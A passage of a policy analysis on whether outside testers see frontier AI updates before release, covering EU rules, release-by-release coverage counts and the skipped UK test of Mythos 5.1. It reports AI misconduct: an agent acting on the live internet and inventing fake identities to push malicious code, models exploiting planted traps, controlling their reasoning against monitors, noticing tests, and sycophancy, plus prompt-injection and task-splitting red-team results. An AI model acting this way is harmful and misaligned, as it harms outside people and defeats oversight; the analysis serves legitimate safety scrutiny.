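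Calling an update the same model does not exempt it from assessment. The details are in the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Like OpenAI's governance framework, the Code requires an updated report when something has materially undermined the company's case for accepting a model's risks. Its examples include further post-training, as well as new tools or more computing power while the model is running, if they materially change what the model can do. A company that deliberately makes such a change must complete a full risk assessment before offering the updated model in the EU.

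The Code also requires independent external evaluators to take part, with two exceptions. One applies when a company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. The other applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Companies apply this second exception separately to each risk, and the model must meet all of these conditions:

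- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no other difference, for example in the model's design or safeguards, that it would expect to increase the risk.

The reference model must either have been through the full risk process, with its report submitted to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the reference model. Under the Code, a company that developed both models is presumed to meet this requirement.

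Version 4.1 would probably fail the exception's test for cyber risk because its coding score rose by fifteen points. If that gain undermined the company's earlier case for accepting that risk, the company would need an external evaluator for cyber risk. Version 4.1 might still qualify for the exception on biological weapons, where its scores hardly moved. This sensibly focuses outside testing on what changed. But a small benchmark has a wide margin of error. Ruling out a five-point rise can take about 250 tasks, so a company that used far fewer could miss a real gain and wrongly conclude that the exception applied. The company is also the first to judge whether its earlier case still holds.

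Article 92 of the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information a company has supplied is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

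This power does not depend on a company deciding that an update is significant, so the AI Office could examine a point release that the developer considered trivial. But nothing requires the office to do so before the update goes on sale, and it may not know about the update until then.

| Rule | Trigger for an update | Outside test required? | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold; no published rule for updates | No; the developer may offer the government up to 30 days' access | None under the order; the Commerce Department has separate export-control powers |
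| California SB 53 | A "substantially modified" version, as the developer's own framework defines it | No; large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | California attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | A substantially modified version | No | New York attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risk; post-training usually counts as part of the same model | Not routinely; the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation | European Commission, through the AI Office |
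| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A change that materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks | Yes, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" for that risk or the company finds no qualified evaluator | European Commission, through the AI Act |

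## Which releases outside testers saw, 2024 to 2026

Most rules let the developer decide whether outsiders see an update before release, so the only way to learn how often they do is to go through the releases one by one. The evidence is scattered across system cards, testers' reports and news stories, and it is much better for some releases than for others.

### How the count works

A release counts if the developer gave it its own name or version number and at least some customers could use it. Two products with the same weights and release date, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, count as one release. A test counts towards coverage only if it took place before release. A tester's findings count as public if the tester published them or if its own statement appears in the system card, but not if the only public source is the developer's summary.

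Gaps in the evidence get one of three labels:

- *Not tested*: a source says that the tester did not get the model before release.
- *Not disclosed*: a test took place, but the tester or the developer kept the details private.
- *Unresolved*: the evidence behind the count neither shows a test nor rules one out. This label does not mean the developer hid anything, and a closer reading of a system card might settle some of these cases.

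The coverage figure below is for Anthropic only. *Anthropic's large language models*, a wiki-style reference page on systems-analysis.ru, gives a dated list of the company's models up to June 30, 2026, and at least four more releases followed by November 9. The OpenAI and Google releases are in the table because someone reported a test of them, so a percentage based on them would be close to 100% even if the companies had released many other models untested. xAI has no row because, although it signed a testing agreement in May 2026, the announcement didn't name a model.

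### The release table

| Date | Release | Outside testers | Domains | Before release? | Testers' own findings public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | | |
| Jun 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK AISI, METR | Autonomy (METR); UK AISI's not disclosed | Yes | METR's, four months later |
| Oct 22, 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US AISI, UK AISI, METR | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Yes | Yes, except UK AISI's biology results |
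| May 22 and Aug 5, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | CAISI, UK AISI | Jailbreak defences | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Apr 7, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | METR, Epoch AI, UK AISI | AI research, cyber | METR and Epoch AI yes; UK AISI unresolved | UK AISI's |
| Jun 9, 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, UK AISI, METR, private firms | Cyber, safeguards, alignment, AI research, biology | Yes | METR's |
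| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Contracted red teamers | Cyber safeguards | Yes | Unresolved |
| Sep 1, 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | METR, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan; reportedly other US organisations | AI research, cyber safeguards | Yes; UK AISI not tested | METR's, in the system card |
| Nov 9, 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | METR, UK AISI | AI research, alignment | Yes | METR's |
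| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| Dec 5, 2024 | o1 | US AISI, UK AISI | Biology, cyber, software and AI development | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Cyber | Unresolved | Yes |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, Irregular | Cyber | UK AISI yes; Irregular unresolved | Yes |
| 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | Cyber | Unresolved | Yes |
| **Google** | | | | | |
| 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Independent testers | Weapons, cyber, manipulation | Unresolved | Unresolved |

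Some of these entries rest on thinner evidence than others. The source for the early tests of Mythos Preview is *Section 2*, an online summary of part of that model's system card. It reports that the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, while Opus 4.6 found two. For Opus 5, the evidence is in the 5.1 system card, where Anthropic writes that it used contracted testers "as with previous models" and that two of them repeated tasks reported in the Opus 5 and Fable 5 cards. Mowshowitz lists separate METR and UK AISI sections in the card for 5.2. According to Kelly, the British government said that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

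It is unresolved whether outside testers saw any of the twelve other named Claude models from the same period before release: 3.5 Haiku, 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5.

### Coverage under different denominators

Coverage here is the number of releases tested before launch divided by the number eligible. The next table gives it as a range because some cases are unresolved. The lower figure assumes that testers saw none of the unresolved releases, and the higher figure assumes that they saw all of them. The last column counts releases that were tested before launch and have public findings from at least one tester.

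| Anthropic releases counted | Number | Any outside tester | Government tester | Tested, with findings public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos family, Apr–Nov 2026 | 4 | 4 (100%) | 2–4 (50–100%) | 4 (100%) |
| All named Claude models, Apr–Nov 2026 | 9 | 5–9 (56–100%) | 2–9 (22–100%) | 4–9 (44–100%) |
| The same nine, plus three updates without a new version number | 12 | 6–12 (50–100%) | 3–12 (25–100%) | 4–11 (33–92%) |
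| All named Claude models since Jun 2024 | 21 | 7–21 (33–100%) | 4–21 (19–100%) | 6–21 (29–100%) |

Outsiders tested every model in Anthropic's top family before release, but there is firm evidence of a government test for only 4 of the company's last 21 models.

One press report could close most of that gap. If Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI missed before release, as Kelly wrote, the institute took part in testing all 18 named releases from June 2024 to Opus 5. With Mythos 5.2, that makes 19 of 21, or 90%. But Kelly may not have counted a model as missed if nobody outside Anthropic evaluated it before launch, which could be the case for small models such as Haiku 4.5. The true figure for government testing is probably well above 19%, but this one report isn't enough to establish that it is close to 90%.

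The lower figure for any outside tester also depends on how releases and testers are counted. Treating Fable and Mythos as separate products adds three releases to the nine, all of them tested, and raises the figure from 56% to 67% with no additional testing. Excluding firms that Anthropic hired would remove Opus 5 from the tested releases and lower the figure from 56% to 44%.

#### Smaller models

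One could reasonably leave smaller models out of the denominator, because testers who have already examined a stronger model will learn little about the worst that a weaker one could do. Anthropic says, for example, that Sonnet 5 "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with its Opus and Mythos models.

This works for raw ability but not for safeguards, which can differ from model to model. Anthropic tries to block requests to find flaws in compiled programs, because attackers need that skill more often than defenders do. In Anthropic's own comparison, Sonnet 5's filters missed some of these requests, while Fable 5.1's did better.

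A new product can also rely on an older model. Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, passes flagged cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks, hiding malicious instructions in material it would read. With the extra defences switched off, 56.87% of the attacks succeeded. Every success came through Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A tester who examined only the new weights would have missed this weakness, so the denominator should include at least the models that serve as fallbacks.

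#### Updates without a new version number

The three extra updates in the table are those that happen to have a public record. The first is the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview from May 2026. UK AISI tested it and published the results, but it is unclear whether the institute had it before Anthropic's partners did. The second is the change to Fable 5's safeguard against helping rival developers. Anthropic (2026) recorded it in the system card's changelog on June 11, and there is no sign that an outsider checked it first. The third is the new cyber classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned in July, which CAISI tested.

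Nobody outside a company knows how many such changes it makes, so no coverage figure can reliably include them all. If Anthropic had made another 20 in those months that no outsider saw, the lower figure for any outside tester would drop from 6 of 12 to 6 of 32, or 19%. Whether that would be worrying depends on what the 20 changes were, since a reworded greeting and a weakened biology filter would each count as one.

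### Patterns by developer, version step, domain and year

The table has too little information to rank the companies. In both 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government institutes flagship models before release. The table shows only that outsiders tested one large Google release. xAI may be absent because outsiders didn't test its models or because the testing wasn't publicized.

The size of a version step only partly explains which releases outside testers saw. The upgraded Sonnet in 2024 kept its old name and still received the most fully documented government test in the table. In the Mythos family, METR tested 5, 5.1 and 5.2. UK AISI tested 5 and 5.2 but not 5.1, so the small version step cannot fully explain the omission. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations the month before,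 after an incident in one of UK AISI's tests.

Being the company's strongest model seems to matter more. All four Mythos releases had an outside tester, while for four of the five other Claude models from the same months, it is unresolved whether they had one. This may be because testers concentrate on the strongest models, but it could equally come from better reporting about famous models.

Most of the public findings from 2026 are about hacking and AI research. UK AISI has published results from its simulated networks, and METR has assessed each Mythos release for its ability to do AI research. Much less is public about biology. The table's only biology results from a government institute come from the two joint tests in 2024. Testers have reason to be cautious about publishing, since a would-be attacker could use detailed scores to choose a model. Outsiders therefore know least about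 biological risk, one of the dangers that most worry developers.

The list of testers has grown, and developers now report more of the results in their own documents. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI published both of their joint reports within weeks of release. For 2026, the table has no US government report on any American model. UK AISI still publishes its own results, though for some models only after release.

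These counts don't measure how thorough the testing was. The coverage table lists Mythos 5 and 5.1 as one tested release each, but METR ran its own hard tasks on Mythos 5 and relied mostly on Anthropic's information for 5.1. For 5.1, METR also wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### Who publishes the findings

When the tester publishes its own report, readers can check the methods and see where the tester disagrees with the developer. A statement from the tester in the system card is second best. METR's section on Mythos 5.1 is about two pages long and includes unflattering points, such as its suspicion that Anthropic may have overestimated how much an earlier model sped up Anthropic's staff. METR also says it drew on another source that it cannot disclose, so readers cannot see all of its reasoning.

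Often the developer tells the story alone. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get it to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. According to Anthropic, the firm reported 11 "candidate breaks". Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts and explained all of them away to some degree:

- In one, the model had found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows.
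- In six, the testers had split the task into harmless-looking pieces and never got a working attack.
- In four, they did get one, but only after a weaker second model had supplied the critical steps.

Anthropic's reading is plausible and detailed enough to follow. The company argues that weaker models could probably have produced comparable results unaided. But a capable attacker would also split a forbidden task into innocent parts. Anthropic does not say in the card whether Trajectory Labs agrees that these sessions should not count as breaks, and only Trajectory Labs' own report could settle that.

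The other two firms found less. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing usable as a weapon. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and extracted useful information on two, both borderline. In a separate set of 24 coding scenarios, its attacker got the model to identify known flaws but never to write a working exploit. These results, too, come from Anthropic's account.

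The system card does not describe every finding from outside testers. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 compare a draft of the 5.1 alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. The comparison showed that staff had grouped the published sandbox incident with two other observations, which the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic confirmed that both came from external partners and said it needed third-party approval to describe them. It considers both less concerning than the sandbox incident. That may well be right, but the public may never learn what an outside tester found, even when company staff thought it worth discussing.

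### CAISI's unpublished evaluations

The largest known gap in the record is on the American side. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, but that total does not establish that its coverage of releases was high. NIST gave the total straight after a sentence that mentions assessments before release, assessments after release and other research, so some of the 40 may not be pre-deployment tests. One model can also account for several evaluations, and some evaluations concerned models that nobody outside the developer could use. For comparison, Anthropic had released 14 named models from June 2024 to May 5, 2026, and CAISI had other companies to cover as well.

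CAISI has published only a small part of this work. Apart from the two joint reports of 2024, its best-known public evaluations concern Chinese models. Axios mentions its evaluation of DeepSeek, and *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Budd, praises the centre for showing publicly how leading Chinese models compare with American ones. This is because anyone can download an open-weight model from a Chinese company and report on it, whereas an American company that hands over an unreleased model expects confidentiality. As a result, the public knows more about the US government's tests of Chinese models, which it could not have examined before release, than about its pre-release tests of American models.

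On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. One of the officials was the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The *Journal* also reported that some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

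ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), a later Associated Press story of November 8, confirms that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" and says that Congress began asking why in August. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The story does not say who ordered the halt, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The account of the order therefore rests on the *Journal*'s sources.

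Gizmodo says CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies despite the halt, and it examined Fable 5's new safeguards that same month. But the public learned of CAISI's favourable verdict from Anthropic, and a company has much less reason to disclose an unfavourable one. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reports that critics fear CAISI's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry.

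Since CAISI stopped publishing in June 2026, the lack of a CAISI report on a model has been no evidence that the centre did not test it. Before then it was weak evidence, because the centre published so little. For example, the *Financial Times* reported that American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. If CAISI was one of them, government coverage of the Mythos family rises by a quarter, but only CAISI and the company could confirm that.

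## Updates that some or all outside testers did not see

For most releases with no known outside test, nobody has said whether outside testers were never given the model or had access but published nothing. For a few updates, a developer, an official or a journalist has said which testers did not get access.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, twelve weeks after Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was better at turning known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic had each model try 250 times to exploit crashes in an old version of Firefox with some protections removed. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 245 times and Mythos 5 221 times. The two were about equal at finding flaws in open-source software (78.7% of attempts against 80.0%). Mythos 5.1 was also the first Claude model to beat Mythos Preview on some of Anthropic's tests of covert ability, in which a model works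 on a hidden task while another AI system watches for it. UK AISI had examined both hacking and monitoring in Mythos 5, so it had earlier results to compare with.

METR had access to the model for ten business days before release, and three private firms attacked the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version. UK AISI had no access before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, citing the *Financial Times* story that broke the news, says comparable American organisations did have access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 the same month after long talks, but it did not have access to Mythos 5.1 either.

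Whether CAISI tested Mythos 5.1 isn't public. Anthropic named no government body in its accounts of the outside work on AI research and cyber safeguards. A senior US official later told Politico that the government wanted to review new models first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is accurate, some part of the US government probably examined Mythos 5.1, though not necessarily CAISI.

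Fable 5.1 has the same weights and went on general sale the same day, so UK AISI could study it as an ordinary customer. That would not have helped much in testing hacking ability, because Fable passes flagged cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8. Testing after the release would also have been too late to influence the launch. eWeek reports that Anthropic had earlier given government researchers models at several stages of development, unreleased configurations and internal security information.

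Anthropic has not publicly explained why it didn't submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI. Its launch post, quoted in Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access. Limited access doesn't explain the missing test, because UK AISI tested Mythos 5 even though that model had also been restricted to selected American organisations.

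The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said UK AISI continued to work closely with the company, and noted that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In private, officials were more worried. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes a fear in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought that likely, and called any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected to that outcome on safety grounds because he thinks UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If he is right, an American test would not have fully replaced the British one.

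#### Was it the first?

Several news outlets called the omission a first. The Next Web wrote that it was the first time a *major* model had been kept from UK AISI before launch. Kelly and Jones wrote, more broadly, that Anthropic had never left the institute out before. All three relied on the *Financial Times*, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Public records confirm that UK AISI tested several earlier Claude releases before launch, including Mythos 5 and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For many others, it is unclear whether the institute took part, so the records don't contradict the claim but can't confirm it for every model. The Next Web's narrower version is safer, because Anthropic could have released a small model without the institute's testing and no newspaper might have noticed.

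#### The incident in July and the later findings

UK AISI had a particular reason to want the new version. On July 28 its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that conceals who is communicating. The institute then reviewed 122 runs of one cyber challenge and found that in 10 of them an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

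In one run, Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The maintainers did not accept the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. UK AISI accepted some responsibility because it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

In September, Anthropic published its own estimate of how much the update had helped. In simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that these rates do not predict behaviour in real use. Although the drop is large, the remaining rate is high enough that an outside test would still have been well worth doing.

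UK AISI and Anthropic published reports on the incident side by side in October, so their cooperation survived the missed test. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often realise they are in a test. A pre-release test of 5.1 might not have settled this, but it would have given the institute its own evidence before customers had the model.

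### Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna

The Next Web suggested using Anthropic's next frontier launch to judge whether Mythos 5.1 had been an exception. That launch came three weeks later, on September 22, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The new model roughly matched Mythos 5.1 at hacking. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models in the same family as GPT-6 Astra.

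OpenAI describes Sol and Luna in an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It rates both as High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, whereas Astra is Critical for cybersecurity, and it gives them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. Their behaviour had mostly improved. In difficult hacking exercises that contained a planted trap, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the trap in 59.6% of cases, and neither new model ever did. However, GPT-6 Sol was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, following instructions about its form or content in 23.2% of cases, up from 16.1% at similar lengths. That could make it harder for an overseer to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning.

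#### What the White House asked for

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

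The evidence that UK AISI did not see these three models before launch is weaker. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to the launches of September 22 and counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. But the headline says only that the companies "could" withhold models, and neither company replied to Kelly's questions before publication. Stan names only one model that Anthropic had held back, Mythos 5.1. No public document establishes whether UK AISI received Opus 5.5, Sol or Luna before launch, or when it first got more than a customer's access. All three are unresolved under the labels used for the release record.

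Neither company gave a public explanation, but the US official said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the models went to partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports this. The reason makes sense for a model that is much better at hacking than anything already available. It makes less sense for Sol and Luna, because UK AISI had already tested their stronger relative, Astra, before Astra's release on September 3. The reason also mostly stops applying on launch day, when foreign customers can buy the model. It still applies in part because testers often get a version without safeguards, which would be more dangerous than the public product if it leaked.

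The National Cyber Director's office had made a related request in June, when it was one of the two White House offices behind the limited preview of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The June request limited which customers got a model early, while the September request was aimed at an ally's safety testers, who were not customers building products with the model.

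#### The reversal in October

On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately replied when Reuters asked about the story, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI would keep its access to models before release. The *Telegraph* credited his lobbying. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed" about that.

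Access returned for at least one important release, Mythos 5.2, which UK AISI tested before Anthropic launched it on November 9. The reversal came too late for pre-release testing of the September models, which had already been on sale for almost three weeks.

### The August 2026 update of GPT-5.6

An update can also go unnoticed because the model keeps its name. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users a new default model and its Plus and Pro subscribers a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. People using Sol in ChatGPT Work or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, stayed on the July version. Two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were then in use, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the update, distinguishes them by month.

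OpenAI treated the August versions as High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and kept the safeguards it had already described for GPT-5.6. We don't know whether any outside tester saw these versions before release. OpenAI did publish a separate system card for the update, even though it kept an old name, which is more than it published for either of two updates in April 2025.

### GPT-4.1 and the flattering GPT-4o

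OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, at first only to software developers. It could read about a million tokens at once, and it fixed 54.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. Some business customers tried it early, but OpenAI named no outside safety tester and published no system card. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model.

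This was a reasonable judgement about the worst the model could do. OpenAI released the more capable o3 two days later, with a system card. The argument was weaker for behaviour, which can get worse even in a model that is not the most capable. Within weeks the AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that, when both models were further trained on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave malicious answers more often than GPT-4o. This finding concerned retrained copies, not the model as sold, but OpenAI let customers retrain GPT-4.1, so it might have been useful for a tester to check for this problem. In May, on the day it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, OpenAI opened a public web page for safety test results.

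The GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025, is the clearest case of a small change going wrong. OpenAI had made several changes to the training, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT became so sycophantic that it endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

No outside tester is known to have seen the update before release. OpenAI later said that it had thought the change fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. Results from the company's standard tests and from a trial with a small number of users looked good, but some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and afterwards admitted that this had been the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured flattery.

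OpenAI then changed its process, saying it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a score. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on checks, add an early trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. It did not commit to giving such updates to an independent tester.

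#### Would an outside test have caught the flattery?

Testing like the government institutes' joint work in 2024 would probably have missed the flattery, because a model can start flattering its users without any change in its scores on biology, hacking or jailbreak tests.

A test for flattery would very likely have caught the change, which was big enough for ordinary users to notice within days. A tester could have written conversations in which a user proposes a bad plan or states something false, run the old and new versions on them, and counted how often each one agreed. If the rate had doubled from 20% to 40%, about 80 conversations per version, using separate samples, would have given an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. A tester who thought to check for flattery could have done this in a day.

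Even if outside testers had detected the problem, that might not have been enough to stop the release. OpenAI's own experts had sensed a problem, but the company gave more weight to the users who liked the model. An outside finding would have been harder to dismiss if it included numbers, and harder still if the tester was free to publish them.

### Why testers missed these releases

Outside testers may not have seen an update because the developer judged it too minor to share, the release schedule left no time, a government asked the developer to hold the model back, or no agreement covered it. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same release.

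| Release | Testers who missed it | Best-supported cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No outside safety tester known | Judged too minor | Fairly strong; OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No outside tester known | Judged too minor | Fairly strong; OpenAI said it had thought the change subtle |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | Unresolved | None established | No evidence either way |
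| Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | Government request | Moderate; Anthropic has not confirmed it |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Possibly UK AISI | Government request | Strong for the request, weak for its effect on these models |

Nothing suggests that Anthropic considered Mythos 5.1 too minor for outside testing, since it called the model its most capable yet and gave it to METR. Government testers don't generally skip models because of a small version change either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists tests by both CAISI and UK AISI.

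Lack of time is also a poor explanation for Mythos 5.1. METR had access for ten business days, so a testable version existed at least two weeks before METR finished. Anthropic could have given UK AISI access in the same period. A tight schedule may have played a part in other cases, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and a company has little reason to admit it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both had memoranda with the British government in 2026, so the problem that year was not a missing agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI's American agreement covered only "major new models", which a company could easily read as excluding GPT-4.1. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute like UK AISI "has no teeth" because the agreements are voluntary.

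#### The case for a government request on Mythos 5.1

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the White House request, and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example. Anthropic's statement that it was coordinating access with the US government fits this, and so does ENISA's lack of access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* had reported in July that companies' lists of early partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official said taking part was voluntary, but after the export controls in June, Anthropic had good reason to doubt that it could freely refuse a government request.

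Some evidence counts against this explanation. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which came two days after that of Mythos 5.1, even though Astra was rated Critical for cybersecurity. If the White House had wanted to keep powerful hacking models from British testers, Astra would have been an obvious one to stop. But the reported request was only that the US government go first, and it may have finished with Astra in time but not with Mythos 5.1. The public record doesn't include the dates of either review.

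The July incident is the main alternative explanation. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations in August, and it may not have wanted to give a stronger model to UK AISI, in whose tests Mythos 5 had attacked real people's projects. But the pause covered only some cyber work, and UK AISI also studies alignment and monitoring, which it could have tested without live internet access. OpenAI's model had also misbehaved in the same tests, though much less often, and OpenAI still shared Astra a few weeks later. The incident may have made Anthropic more willing to agree to a request, but it does not easily explain a complete refusal.

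Knowing when the White House first made its request would help to decide between these explanations, but no public account gives the date. Politico reported the request more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. If officials made it before September 1, it is very probably why UK AISI missed the model. If they first asked later in the month, Anthropic must have had another reason, which it has not disclosed.

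## Short access windows and limited testing capacity

METR had Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release, while UK AISI did not get it at all. METR (2026) had the same ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later. (The Opus test settles a case that was unresolved in the coverage count. Opus 5.5 did have an outside tester before launch, so at least six of Anthropic's nine named releases from April to November 2026 had one, not five.)

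### Access that testers have stated

Testers were complaining about short access windows before 2026. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said automated tests had made its process more efficient.

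Apollo Research received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before release, and another on January 26. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no flagrant misalignment, but the model's output often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial new experiments, which would have taken too long to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

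| Model | Tester | Stated access before release | What the tester did not achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 12 days from first checkpoint to release | A formal assessment |
| Claude Mythos 5 | METR | No length given | An upper limit on the model's abilities |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | No length given | A robust measurement of ability on long software tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | More than a small number of its own tests |
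| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days | More than a "preliminary" evaluation, with five tasks |

METR lacked more than time when it assessed Mythos 5. It wrote that a more confident assessment would also need more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. METR dates its observations of Mythos 5.2 to September 23, nearly seven weeks before the model went on sale, so the release date was not the tightest limit there either. In October, METR finished a separate study of AI research at Anthropic that drew on much more internal information.

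A developer can still cite a limited test to support its own conclusions. Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1's risk from automated AI research as low, and said in the system card's summary that METR's findings were consistent with this rating. That was accurate, but METR had drawn most of its evidence from Anthropic.

### Where the time goes

METR's best-known measurement is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the number of hours a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how staff measure a model's time horizon.

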